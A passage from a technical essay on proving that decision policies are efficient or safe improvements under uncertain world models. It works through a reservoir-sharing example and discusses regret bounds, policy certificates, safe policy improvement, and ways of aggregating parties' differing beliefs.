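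At the same weights, A's lowest score is 3, so its certificate is 6 − 3 = 3. Its true gap is smaller, at 1 without randomising and 1.8 with it.

Policy B is also efficient in both models, but no single set of weights proves it. B has the highest score in M0 only if the farmers' weight is at least 0.75, and in M1 only if that weight is at most 0.3. The smallest certificate for B, which equal weights give, is 2, although B's gap is zero in both models.

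The engineers can avoid the problem by using separate weights and bounds for each model. The weights (0.8, 0.2) prove B efficient in M0, and (0.2, 0.8) prove it efficient in M1. With weights (0.3, 0.7) in M1, the highest score is 4.8 and A scores 3. The difference of 1.8 is exactly A's gap when randomising is allowed. By linear programming duality, some weights always give the exact gap in a finite MDP if the parties may randomise.

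Separate certificates take more work to check, since a list of 100 models needs 100 certificates. If U is infinite, the engineers have to divide it into a finite number of pieces. For a chance of rain between 0.3 and 0.5, they could use 20 narrow intervals, each with its own weights and bounds.

### Regret is a tighter measure

Even when one set of weights works well for every model, h and g can be far apart because they come from different models. With weights (0.6, 0.4), the highest score is 6.6, which D achieves in M1, and D's lowest score is 5.4, in M0. The certificate for D is therefore 1.2, but D is only 0.6 below the best score of 6 in M0, and nothing beats it in M1.

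A policy's regret in a model is how far its score falls below the best score in that model. By the averaging argument above, this regret is at least the policy's Pareto gap in the same model, so an upper bound on regret that holds in every model is also a certificate. For each of the five policies, the table compares the certificates with the policy's largest Pareto gap over the two models, allowing lotteries.

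| Policy | Two-sided, (0.5, 0.5) | Two-sided, (0.6, 0.4) | Largest regret, (0.6, 0.4) | Largest true gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| S | 3 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2 |

The difference between the two methods can be much greater than this. Suppose the engineers add a rainy model to U, in which every policy is worth 10 more to each party than in M0. The differences between policies are the same as in M0, so every policy's largest regret stays the same. But separate bounds count in full the errors that all policies share. With equal weights, the two-sided certificate for D rises from 0 to 10, because the rivals' bounds include the gain from rain and D's doesn't.

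A planner can also look for the minimax regret policy, the one whose largest regret over U is smallest. With weights (0.6, 0.4), this is D if the parties may not randomise. A lottery that picks D with probability 6/7 and A with probability 1/7 lowers the largest regret from 0.6 to 0.51. However, the lottery is worth (8.14, 3) in M1, where D dominates it with (9, 3). The planner would therefore give up D, which is efficient in both models, for a policy that is inefficient in M1. Minimax regret gives the smallest certificate for the chosen weights, but it may replace an efficient policy with an inefficient one.

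### Computing minimax regret

If the models in a finite list differ only in rewards, the planner can find the minimax regret policy by solving a linear programme. The programme minimises a number t, subject to the policy's score in each model being within t of the best score there. Early work concentrated on uncertain rewards. *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes* (2009) studied the gap between a strategy chosen before the true parameters are known and the best strategy chosen afterwards, and looked for the strategy that minimises the largest such gap.

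Uncertain transition probabilities are harder to handle. *Regret Based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues, 2013) extends the approach to them by sampling models. Its exact method, a linear programme in which some variables must be whole numbers, covers only policies that depend on the current state alone and never randomise, and it becomes slow for larger problems. The paper also proposes a faster approximation that adds up how far each action's immediate reward falls short of the best available at that moment. This ignores where the actions lead, so it can be badly wrong when an action with a slightly lower immediate reward has bad consequences later.

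Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, take later consequences into account. They study tasks that end when the system reaches a goal, without discounting, and minimise costs. With higher values better, their main equation for a policy that takes action a in state s is:

regret(s) = loss(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · regret(s′)

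The loss is how much worse it is to take action a now and act optimally afterwards than to act optimally from the start. Adding up the losses along a run cancels the optimal values from one step to the next, leaving the policy's total regret.

Their algorithm turns this into a game in which an adversary picks a model from U at every step to maximize the regret. They claim the result is exact if the uncertainty about each state-action pair is independent of the rest. But the optimal values cancel only if the model is the same at every step, which independence does not ensure.

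Suppose a month is equally likely to be dry or wet. The operators then send the farmers' water through a pipe, which loses exactly 1 unit, or through an old canal, which loses either 0 or 2. In the model, the canal is a single state that the water can reach in either kind of month. The canal's loss is the only uncertain number, so there is no other uncertain number for it to depend on.

The policy "canal if dry, pipe if wet" has an expected regret of 0.5 whether the canal loses 0 or 2. If the canal loses 0, the regret is 0 in a dry month and 1 in a wet one. If it loses 2, the regret is 1 in a dry month and 0 in a wet one. In the game, however, nature can set the loss to 2 in the dry month and 0 in the wet one, so the computed regret is 1. The computed regret of always using the canal is also 1, which is correct. The algorithm therefore gives both policies the same regret, although the first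 has half the worst-case regret of the second.

The game's answer still works as a certificate. Nature can pick the same model every time, so the answer is never below the true regret.

Rigter and colleagues note that exact optimisation is intractable if the uncertainties are connected. They reduce nature's advantage by holding the model fixed for n steps at a time. Multiplying n by a whole number never raises the bound but increases the computing time.

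They tested the method on three problems. In the first, a doctor chooses among three treatments each day for a patient who may respond differently from the average. In the second, a rescuer crosses a map with swamps and obstacles in uncertain places. In the third, an underwater glider crosses part of the Norwegian Sea without knowing the hour of departure, so U contains 12 hourly forecasts of the currents. With large enough n, the method generally had lower regret than the alternatives, including Ahmed and colleagues' approximation. The whole-number programme was competitive, but it could not solve the medical problem within ten minutes.

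These regrets cover only the sampled models. For the medical problem, Rigter and colleagues sampled 15 models to choose a policy and then measured regret on 100 new ones. One method had the lowest average on the 15 models, and a different method had the lowest on the 100. A regret limit over sampled models is therefore not a certificate for an infinite U, however many samples the planner takes.

### Certificates that shrink as data arrives

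So far U has been fixed. If the operators can try policies and learn from the results, they can replace U with a confidence set, a range of models that contains the true one with high probability and narrows as data accumulate. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) applies the two-sided bound to such a set. Before each episode, a run of fixed length, its algorithm outputs its policy and two guarantees: an interval that contains the policy's expected total reward, and a limit on how far the policy falls short of the best one. If the guarantees are too weak, a hospital could step in before treating a patient.

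The algorithm computes an optimistic value, like h, for every state and action, and chooses the actions with the highest optimistic values. It then computes a pessimistic value, like g, for the chosen policy. The certificate is the difference between the two values at the starting state. Choosing optimistically also helps shrink the certificate later, because an untried action keeps a high optimistic value, so the algorithm tries it and learns its effects. Trying these actions removes the uncertainty about rivals that blocks efficiency proofs from old records, but it may be unacceptable if an untried action could empty the reservoir.

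The pessimistic value is harder to compute because the algorithm chooses and evaluates its policy using the same data, which causes the optimizer's curse. The usual remedy is a confidence range for the transition probabilities that is valid for whichever policy the algorithm chooses. This widens the intervals by a factor of √S, where S is the number of states. Dann and colleagues avoid this factor in the main term by using the known rate at which their policy approaches the best one.

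A certificate equal to the largest possible shortfall would always be correct and never useful, so they also require certificates to improve. Suppose there are S states, A actions and H steps per episode, and each reward is between 0 and 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, they prove that the number of episodes with a certificate above ε is at most:

S·A·H²/ε² + S²·A·H³/ε

No algorithm can improve on the first term by more than constant and logarithmic factors, so the result is close to the best possible when ε is very small. For moderate ε the second term dominates. With 20 states, 4 actions, 12 monthly steps and ε = 0.5, the first term is about 46,000 and the second is about 5.5 million. An episode here is a year, so the guarantee has no practical use for a single reservoir, though it could be useful for a simulator or a website with millions of visitors.

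In a simulation with 10 states and 40 actions, Dann and colleagues changed the mix of customers after 2 million episodes. Both the policy's shortfall and the certificates jumped. The certificates had a correlation of 0.94 with the true shortfalls, which the algorithm could not observe. This is encouraging for using certificates as an alarm, but a high correlation doesn't mean that they were close to the shortfalls in size.

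*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* recommends that operators deploy the current policy only when its certificate falls below a tolerance they have chosen, and otherwise collect more data. Several parties could do the same by running the algorithm on a weighted sum of their rewards, since a limit on the shortfall in the weighted score also limits the Pareto gap. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, the certificate would hold for all episodes simultaneously. It would never reach zero after a finite number of episodes, so this kind of data can prove that a policy is nearly efficient but not exactly efficient.

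### Improving on the status quo

The parties could settle for less than efficiency and ask only that nobody loses compared with the status quo S. A robust improvement is a policy that is at least as good as S for every party in every model. Proving this requires a comparison with only one policy, usually the one that produced most of the data. The proof also remains valid when someone thinks of a new alternative, such as lining the canals. A new alternative can invalidate a certificate of efficiency, but it cannot turn an improvement on S into a loss.

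Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, study the case of one party. They look for the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement on a baseline π_B:

max over π of min over M in U of [ V(π, M) − V(π_B, M) ]

The answer is never negative, because the planner can always keep the baseline.

A more common test compares the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case. Petrik and colleagues show that this test can reject a policy that is better in every model. In their example, the baseline makes a poor choice in a state that the engineers understand well and the right choice in a state with very uncertain results. Correcting the poor choice raises the value from 10 to 11 in one model and from −10 to −9 in the other, but the test rejects the new policy because its worst case, −9, is below the baseline's best case, 10.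 In the reservoir example, A is never worse than S, but the test rejects A because it could yield 3 and S could yield 4.

Comparing the two policies within each model avoids this, but makes the calculation much harder. Finding the worst case for a single policy is easy when the uncertainty is independent for each state and action. Even then, finding the model in which a fixed policy gains least over the baseline is NP-hard, because both policies must be evaluated under the same probabilities. A single model in which the new policy does worse is enough to refute a claimed improvement, but there is no known fast way to confirm an improvement in general.

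The problem becomes easy if the engineers know exactly what happens under the baseline, because the baseline's value is then the same in every model. Petrik and colleagues use this in an approximate method that treats the baseline's transition probabilities as exact and keeps the uncertainty about all other actions. The approximation is reasonable if the data comes from years of following the baseline, but the result is a proof only if the baseline's probabilities really are exact.

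The experiments covered two problems: guiding customers through a website, and buying and selling electricity with a battery. In the website problem, the method improved on the baseline even with few samples, by changing the baseline's choices only where the model was reliable. Trusting the estimated model completely could produce a policy significantly worse than the baseline. In the battery problem, the physics of charging is known, so only the movements between 10 price levels are uncertain, rather than the transitions for all 1,000 combinations of state and action. The approximate method performed best in most cases there.

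### Improving for every party at once

*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) extends safe improvement to several objectives. The user supplies weights, and the method seeks the policy with the highest weighted score among those that, with high probability, are no worse than the baseline on any objective. The user can choose the weights badly without harming any objective much, since the weights only determine how the improvement is divided among the objectives.

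The method estimates one model from the data and imposes two conditions in every state. The new policy's choice of actions must be at least as good as the baseline's for each objective in the estimated model, and it must stay close to the baseline where there is little data. To enforce the second condition, the method multiplies each change in an action's probability by the model's error for that action and requires the total to be at most ε. Adding objectives increases the error bound only slightly, because the bound grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

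The method guarantees that no objective falls by more than ε · v_max/(1 − γ), where v_max is the largest possible value. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the settings in some of the tests, this bound is ten times v_max, so it rules out nothing. Even with ε = 0.01, the bound equals v_max. Evidence that the method is safe in practice therefore has to come from the experiments.

In the first experiment, an agent crossed a 10 by 10 grid with two objectives, reaching the goal quickly and avoiding pits. Satija and colleagues generated 100 random grids, used between 10 and 2,000 recorded runs from the baseline, and aimed for a failure rate of at most 10%. Maximising only the weighted score often made one objective worse, no matter how much data there was. Requiring an improvement in the estimated model without limiting changes to the baseline policy often failed when there was little data. The failure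 rate of their method stayed below 10% at every data size, provided ε was not too large.

The second experiment used records of 20,954 intensive care patients with sepsis. The two objectives were survival and avoiding treatments that doctors had given fewer than 10 times in similar situations. The table shows estimated results for two choices of weights, with survival first. Survival scores run from −100 to 100, and a lower penalty for rare treatments is better.

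| Policy | Weights | Survival | Rare-treatment penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Weighted score alone | (1, 0) | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Satija and colleagues | (1, 0) | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Weighted score alone | (1, 1) | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| Satija and colleagues | (1, 1) | 86.8 | 2.5 |

With weights (1, 0), optimizing the weighted score alone doubled the penalty. The resulting survival figure of 97.7 is hard to believe because it relies on treatments that the data barely covers. A policy trained only on survival recommended drugs that raise blood pressure in 562 of the 722 situations where doctors usually gave none, compared with 93 for the safe policy with weights (1, 1). Satija and colleagues warn that these results are estimates from records and that the policies are not ready for use on patients.

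The table also shows that a safe improvement can be far from efficient. With weights (1, 0), which count only survival, the safe method reached a survival score of 66.1 and a penalty of 13.4. With weights (1, 1), it did much better on both, including survival. Satija and colleagues don't claim that their policies are optimal, and they doubt that anyone could support such a claim from old records without unrealistic assumptions.

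### Can one policy be both?

The reservoir parties would ideally want a policy that improves on S for everyone in both models and is also efficient in both. The two lists are:

- Robust improvements on S: A and C. A gives each party 2 more in M0 and the same in M1, and C gives each party 1 more in both.
- Efficient in both models: B and D. In M0, B leaves the town with 3 instead of 4, and D does the same to the farmers.

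No policy is on both lists, and lotteries don't help. The only efficient lotteries mix A with B or A with D in M0, and B with D in M1, so only B and D themselves are efficient in both models.

However, a lottery over policies can improve on S by more than any single policy can. Petrik and colleagues found that the best guaranteed improvement may require randomising, and that the loss from not randomising can be arbitrarily large. In the reservoir example, a lottery that picks A with probability 1/6, B with probability 1/2 and D with probability 1/3 gives each party an expected 5.5 in M0 and 4.5 in M1. That is 1.5 more than under S in both models, while C guarantees only 1 more.

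No lottery can guarantee every party a gain of more than 1.5 over S. The proof weights the farmers' gain by 0.55 in M0 and 0.175 in M1, and the town's gain by 0.2 in M0 and 0.075 in M1. The weighted gain is 1.5 for A, B and D, 1 for C and 0 for S, so no lottery can have a weighted gain above 1.5. All four weights are positive, so the lottery is also multi-scenario efficient.

The lottery is inefficient in both models, since both parties would do better with A in M0 and with a lottery between B and D in M1. But its Pareto gap is only 0.5 in M0, as the weights (0.6, 0.4) prove, and 0.3 in M1, as the weights (0.3, 0.7) prove. Parties unsure which model is true could therefore accept the lottery knowing that each expects at least 1.5 more than today, and that they are missing a joint improvement of at most 0.5.

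## What if the parties themselves believe different world models?

So far, nobody has had to say how likely each model is. Now suppose the farmers are 90% sure that M0 is right, while the town is 90% sure that M1 is. Each party can use its own odds to calculate what it expects from each policy. The table shows these estimates next to what the parties (farmers first) would expect if they both thought the two models equally likely.

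| Policy | Farmers' own estimate | Town's own estimate | Both parties at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.7 | 3.3 | (4.5, 4.5) |
| B | 6.5 | 5.7 | (4.5, 4.5) |
| C | 4.9 | 4.1 | (4.5, 4.5) |
| D | 3.6 | 3.6 | (6, 6) |
| S | 3.9 | 3.1 | (3.5, 3.5) |

B dominates every other policy when each party's outcomes are weighted by its own beliefs, but D does when both parties' outcomes are weighted at even odds on M0 and M1. Highly robust and multi-scenario efficiency compare policies model by model, which does not decide between B and D because both are efficient in M0 and in M1.

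A bet shows the same conflict more simply. Suppose a policy makes the party whose model turns out to be wrong pay 1 to the other. Each party gives its own model probability 0.9, so it expects to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8, and by their own beliefs the bet dominates not betting. But the bet creates no water or money in either model. It only moves 1 from the town to the farmers in M0, and from the farmers to the town in M1. If each extra unit is worth the same to a party however much it already has, a bet of 10 looks ten times as good. Any policy that leaves both parties with something to stake is then inefficient by their own beliefs.

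### Agreement for opposite reasons

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), Mongin calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. One group wants it because they expect it to sweep away the country's old way of life. The other group loves the old way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Mongin argues that an outside body should not treat this agreement as a reason to build the bridge, because a bare preference is not a reason. The body has to look at the reasons behind the preferences, and these contradict each other.

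He tentatively proposes that a planner must respect unanimous preferences only if the parties also agree about which events are more likely and which outcomes are better. The farmers and the town disagree about which model is more likely, so under this proposal a planner need not endorse their bet, but need not forbid it either.

One objection is that people also agree to ordinary trades for different reasons. If Alice swaps her banana for Bob's apple because she likes apples and he likes bananas, it would be odd to call their agreement spurious. Mongin's paper suggests a reply. He separates the principle that everyone's preferences should count from the principle that a planner should choose what raises everyone's welfare, and he thinks the second deserves to be taken seriously. The swap raises both people's welfare, but the bet doesn't in either model.

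Mongin also describes a theorem showing that a planner cannot simply respect every unanimous preference. If the planner follows the same rules of rational choice as the parties, doing so generally means taking over one party's probabilities or one party's values. Bets show why. Suppose the planner thinks M0 has probability q and gives the parties weights w₁ and w₂. Consider a bet that pays the farmers x in M0 and costs them y in M1. Both parties want it whenever y is between x/9 and 9x. The planner's score for the bet is:

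(w₁ − w₂) · (q·x − (1 − q)·y)

This is positive for every bet that both parties want only if the planner either favours the farmers and is at least 90% sure of M0, or favours the town and is at least 90% sure of M1.

### Counting agreement only where beliefs agree

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, keep the Pareto condition only for choices on which the parties' beliefs are the same. They prove that society's probabilities are then a weighted average of the parties' probabilities, and its values a weighted average of the parties' values. The condition does not apply to the bet, because the parties' beliefs about M0 differ. With equal weights in both averages, the planner assigns the models equal probability and the bet scores zero. The planner also prefers D to B, scoring them 6 and 4.5, although both parties prefer B.

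The main objection is that parties can hold identical beliefs and all be wrong for a reason the planner could have spotted. Mongin gives an example against his own remedy. An urn holds a few white balls, say 10%, and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, then estimate the probability that they drew an even number of white balls between them. Someone who drew a white ball answers 10%, the chance that the other person also drew one. If both answer 10%, they agree, and the restricted condition commits the planner to betting against an even number. But anyone who hears both answers can work out that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even.

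*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises this objection to the 2004 condition and adds that a planner who knows the parties' beliefs well enough to apply it already knows enough to pool their private information. The natural reply is to pool the information first. If the two people in Mongin's example told each other their answers, both would see the mistake and agree on the truth. Likewise, the farmers and the town should exchange their rainfall records before anyone relies on their agreement about the reservoir. Only the disagreement that remains after the exchange is a problem for the Pareto condition.

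Later papers change how society forms its beliefs. In *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016), society holds an uncertainty set of probability distributions, each a weighted average of the individuals' own. If the farmers are 90% sure of M0 and the town is 10% sure, the largest such set contains every probability of M0 from 0.1 to 0.9.

### A belief that everyone could share

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) keeps the usual Pareto requirement that everyone affected by a switch must prefer it by their own beliefs. It adds that there must be some single belief under which all of them would prefer the switch, though nobody has to hold that belief.

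This allows deals that share risk between people who disagree. In their example, a computer scientist is 90% sure that her start-up will make $10 million, but she won't risk the initial $1 million herself. An investor who gives the company only a 30% chance puts up the money in return for half the profit, and expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. They would both still want the deal if they agreed on any chance of success above one in six.

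The bet fails the test because, under any shared probability q for M0, the farmers expect 2q − 1 and the town expects 1 − 2q, which cannot both be positive.

Gilboa and his co-authors also prove that a suitable shared belief exists exactly when, for every set of weights on the parties affected, the weighted sum of their gains is positive in at least one model. Such a belief is therefore a short proof that a switch is more than a bet, and a set of weights for which the sum is positive in no model is a short proof that it is only a bet. For the switch from D to B, equal weights give −1 in M0 and −2 in M1, so the farmers and the town agree on B only because their beliefs differ.

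Under the equal weights used to prove D efficient in both models, no policy scores higher than D in either one. So no shared belief about M0 and M1 could make both parties prefer another policy. If both want to leave D, they must disagree about the models. Checking this doesn't require knowing what either party believes, which is useful when they are reluctant to say.

The usual objection is that everyone involved may find the shared belief absurd. In another of the paper's examples, Abigail is certain of state 1 and Bart is certain of state 2. Each can keep 2 or join an investment. State 1 would bring Abigail 3 and Bart nothing, state 2 would do the reverse, and state 3 would give both of them 4. They both invest, and the investment passes the test because it would attract two people who thought the three states equally likely. Yet Abigail and Bart both consider state 3 impossible. The paper's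 reply is that people with contradictory beliefs cannot all be right, so they may all be wrong, and that a change to such a widely accepted criterion should rule out as little as possible.

*Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014) proposes a stricter version, which requires everyone to prefer the change under each party's belief in turn. This version rejects Abigail and Bart's investment, since Bart gets nothing if Abigail is right, and it accepts the start-up. Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the no-betting test may be too narrow for people who don't have definite probabilities, such as parties who plan with an uncertainty set.

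The no-betting test also never rejects a bet the parties have already made. Calling the bet off is not an improvement either, because both would object. The test leaves B and D unranked for the same reason.

### Every belief between the parties' own

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) do condemn some bets in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*. They consider a planner who is sure that some of the parties' beliefs are distorted but doesn't know whose. The planner evaluates a policy under every weighted average of the parties' beliefs, each time as if everybody held that average belief. The policy is belief-neutral inefficient if it is inefficient under all of these beliefs, and belief-neutral efficient if it is efficient under all of them.

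Their main example is a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson about whether a pillow had natural filling. Joe was 90% sure that it did, and Bob was 90% sure that it did not. The loser would pay the winner $100. They had to cut the pillow open to check, and the winner would spend $50 replacing it. Each expected to gain 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = $35. But whatever the filling, they would lose $50 in total. Under any belief between Joe's and Bob's, both would be better off leaving the pillow alone and having one pay the other a suitable fixed sum, so the bet is belief-neutral inefficient.

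The bet between the farmers and the town costs nothing to settle. If both parties are risk-neutral, it passes this test, because under any shared belief it only moves an expected amount from one party to the other. It fails if they are risk-averse, because both would prefer a fixed payment equal to that expected amount.

When the parties cannot pay each other, policy B is neither belief-neutral efficient nor belief-neutral inefficient. D dominates it at even odds, but at 90% on M0 no other policy gives the farmers as much. If the parties can pay each other, B is belief-neutral inefficient. Their values under D add up to 12 in both models, compared with 10 and 8 under B, so for any shared belief there is a payment that makes D better for both.

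The criterion ignores what the parties want given their own beliefs. Its inventors accept that this is paternalistic but argue that the paternalism is limited. A planner may apply the criterion only with good evidence that beliefs are distorted, and it counts only losses that come from people's disagreement, not from one person's odd view. The criterion can also fail to give an answer. If Bob had thought the pillow was probably poisonous, and removing a poisonous pillow were worth $100 to the public, the wager would have produced a loss under Joe's belief and a gain under Bob's.

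### Weights that move with the evidence

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, start from the opposite position. Their goal is efficiency as judged by the parties' own beliefs, and they work out how an agent such as a company or a robot must behave over time to achieve it when it serves several parties.

Suppose the operators have one spare unit of water to hand out at the end of each of two months, after seeing whether the month was wet. The unit is worth 1 to whoever gets it. The farmers think that each month is wet with probability 0.8, the town thinks 0.4, and both think the months are independent. With starting weights w₁ and w₂, the operators want the policy that maximises:

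w₁ · (water the farmers expect to get) + w₂ · (water the town expects to get)

Each party uses its own probabilities here. Let h be a possible weather record, such as "wet, dry", and let P₁(h) and P₂(h) be the probabilities that the farmers and the town give it. Handing the unit to the farmers after h adds w₁P₁(h) to the total, and handing it to the town adds w₂P₂(h). So the operators should compare these two products and give the unit to the party with the larger one. When another month passes, each party's product is multiplied by the probability that party had given to that month's weather. Rescaling the products so that they add up to 1 gives the parties' current weights:

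current weight of party i = w_i P_i(h) / ( w₁P₁(h) + w₂P₂(h) )

The table starts from equal weights.

| Weather so far | Farmers' probability | Town's probability | Farmers' weight | Who gets the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.67 | farmers |
| Dry | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.25 | town |
| Wet, wet | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.80 | farmers |
| One of each, in a given order | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.40 | town |
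| Dry, dry | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.10 | town |

The farmers expect 0.8 units in the first month and 0.64 in the second, or 1.44 in all. The town expects 0.6 and 0.84, which is also 1.44. Splitting the water evenly would give each of them 1 unit.

The formula is the same as Bayes' rule for updating the probability of a hypothesis, but the numbers it updates here are the priorities of the parties. Critch and Russell prove that it holds for any number of steps and parties, provided that the parties may randomise over policies. If the parties share the same beliefs, every observation multiplies all the weights equally and they never change, which gives back John Harsanyi's classic theorem that an efficient policy maximises a fixed weighted sum. (The paper allows starting weights of zero, which, as in the case of a single model, guarantee only weak efficiency.)

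Fixed weights can rule out the policy that both parties want when an extra unit is worth less to a party that already has some. In Critch and Russell's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right about the colour, each expects 27. A robot with fixed equal weights always cuts the cake in half, because two halves are worth 40 in total and one whole is worth only 30, so each party gets 20. Critch and Russell prove that no other fixed weights give both parties an expected 27.

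### Would the parties keep to it?

Both parties would sign such a policy at the outset. But it is a pure bet by the no-betting test, since every unit that goes to one party is lost to the other. Together the parties expect 2.88 units of water, but there are only 2.

The weights can also change quickly. If four of the first ten months are wet, as the town's model predicts, the farmers' weight falls from 50% to about 2%. The formula doesn't prevent a party from ending up with almost no weight. A party gains weight by better predicting anything the agent observes, even a cake colour that neither party cares about.

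Critch and Russell note that contracts of this kind attract the parties only if they remain willing to honour them after the implicit bets have been settled. A town that has received nothing after two wet months may not be willing. The parties could limit the stakes from the start. If the winner of each month's unit gets three quarters of it and the loser one quarter, each party expects 1.22 units and is guaranteed at least 0.5. This split is inefficient by their own beliefs, but farmers who would go bankrupt without water should prefer it. The parties could also limit themselves to robust improvements on the status quo, which harm nobody in any of the models.

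Critch and Russell also assume that the parties know each other's beliefs and have finished learning from them. Otherwise the operators might be settling a bet that the parties would have called off after talking, as the people in Mongin's urn example would.

There is still a case for the bets. The paper's motive is to make rivals, such as two nations, prefer sharing an AI system to racing to build their own. Rivals may sign a contract that lets each side profit from its beliefs even if they would reject an even split. A planner would then have to compare the bet with a race that harms both sides in every model, which may be worse than the bet.

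### Whose beliefs a certificate uses

A certificate's numbers alone don't show whether it relies on a bet. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler describe two problems with the same mathematics. In one, Alice values an apple twice as much as a banana, and Bob values a banana twice as much as an apple. In the other, Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost over $100 a barrel in a year, Bill thinks the chance is 1/3, and they can bet a dollar on it. The same weights certify the outcomes of the fruit trade and the bet. A checker can tell the two cases apart only if the certificate labels which numbers are values, which are probabilities, and whose they are.

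Some versions of decision theory use probabilities only as a device for describing choices, so one might object that this distinction is artificial. Gilboa and his co-authors reply that people treat beliefs and tastes differently. It makes sense to ask an expert about the chance of rain, and to call someone's answer mistaken, but not to ask an expert what one's tastes should be.

A certificate of efficiency by the parties' own beliefs should therefore contain each party's model, the date that party committed to it and the starting weights. It must also specify whether the available policies include payments that depend on which model proves right, because allowing them can make an efficient policy inefficient. With such payments, for example, the parties could follow D and agree that the farmers get all 12 in M0 and the town gets all 12 in M1. Each would then expect 10.8, more than under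 B.

Such a certificate is also larger than one for a single model, because the bound for each water level depends on the current weights too. Without a shortcut, each water level needs a bound for every possible weather record, and a year of wet and dry months has 8,191 of these, counting the empty record at the start. If the parties treat the months as independent with fixed probabilities, the weights depend only on the date and the number of wet months so far, so 91 bounds are enough for each water level. Anyone who checks the policy partway through the year must recompute the weights from the rainfall record, because the policy may no longer maximise the sum with the weights the parties signed.

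## What if the true world lies outside the set of models?

The farmers lean towards M0 and the town towards M1, but the reservoir may follow neither. In that case the engineers' proofs about U = {M0, M1} are still correct, but the parties can't rely on them. D may give one of the parties less than 3, and another policy may dominate D. How much this should worry them depends on how the engineers built U.

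### Sets built from records

Suppose the reservoir has records for 1,200 months, 480 of them wet. The best single estimate for the chance of a wet month is 0.4, and a standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a 95% confidence range of 0.37 to 0.43. But an MDP has many unknown probabilities, and the set contains the true model only if every range contains the true probability. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) therefore divides the permitted error among the ranges. With 80 unknown probabilities, each range may miss the true value with probability at most 0.05/80, which widens the range for a wet month to 0.35 to 0.45.

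The confidence level is based on the assumption that the chance of rain stayed the same for a century and will not change now. The basic method also needs a complete list of possible next states. If the engineers leave the collapse of the main canal off that list, every model in the set gives it zero probability, however wide the other ranges are.

A hundred years without a collapse doesn't justify setting the chance of collapse to zero. A canal with a 0.25% chance of collapsing each month would still last that long 5% of the time. At that risk, the risky releases from the earlier canal example are worth 80 to each party instead of 100, while the safe ones are worth 99.

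Schnitzer and colleagues point out that engineers can estimate a policy's performance directly from trial runs, without a list of transitions, although such methods usually cover only a limited number of steps. These estimates can support a lower bound on that policy's performance, but not a claim that it is Pareto optimal.

### Sampled environments

An all-weather drone needs a policy that works on days not covered in training. Schnitzer and colleagues treat each day as a separate MDP drawn from an unknown distribution. For the drone, they learned a policy from 300 simulated environments and tested it on 300 others. In each test environment, they recorded up to a million runs, built an interval MDP from them and calculated a lower bound on the policy's performance. They used the lowest of the 300 bounds as the guarantee.

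Suppose first that the 300 performances were known exactly. If more than a share ε of all environments were worse than the worst one tested, the probability that all 300 draws missed them would be at most (1 − ε)³⁰⁰, which falls to 1% at about ε = 1.5%. So with 99% confidence, performance falls below the guarantee in at most about 1.5% of new environments. The paper's figure is 2.7% because the performances are estimates and a few of the lower bounds may be wrong.

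The drone's guaranteed chance of reaching the target safely was 0.710, and the true worst chance in the tests was 0.711. Only about 0.3% of environments fell below the guarantee. Ignoring the ten worst test environments can raise the guaranteed performance, but also raises the risk bound to 7.5%.

The theorem works for any measure of performance that has a lower bound in each environment, so engineers could apply it to the Pareto gap. They would calculate the two-sided certificate, h(s0) − g(s0), in each of the 300 environments. The largest value would be an upper bound on the gap in all but 2.7% of new environments, with 99% confidence. But if nobody has tried an action in some environment, its transition probabilities there can be almost anything, and h becomes too high to be useful.

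The guarantee also requires new environments to come from the same distribution as the test environments. If engineers test on 300 simulated climates, the guarantee covers only climates that their simulator would produce, and the real one may not be among them.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues sort the ways of building a world model into six levels by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The reservoir examples are added for illustration.

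| Level | World model | For the reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | A controller trained on past releases |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts next month's level |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models from the scientific literature | A program that proposes many hydrological models and should give credence to the published ones |
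| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Equations that hydrologists have checked line by line |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | A water balance that provably follows from physics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A rule that is safe whatever the river does |

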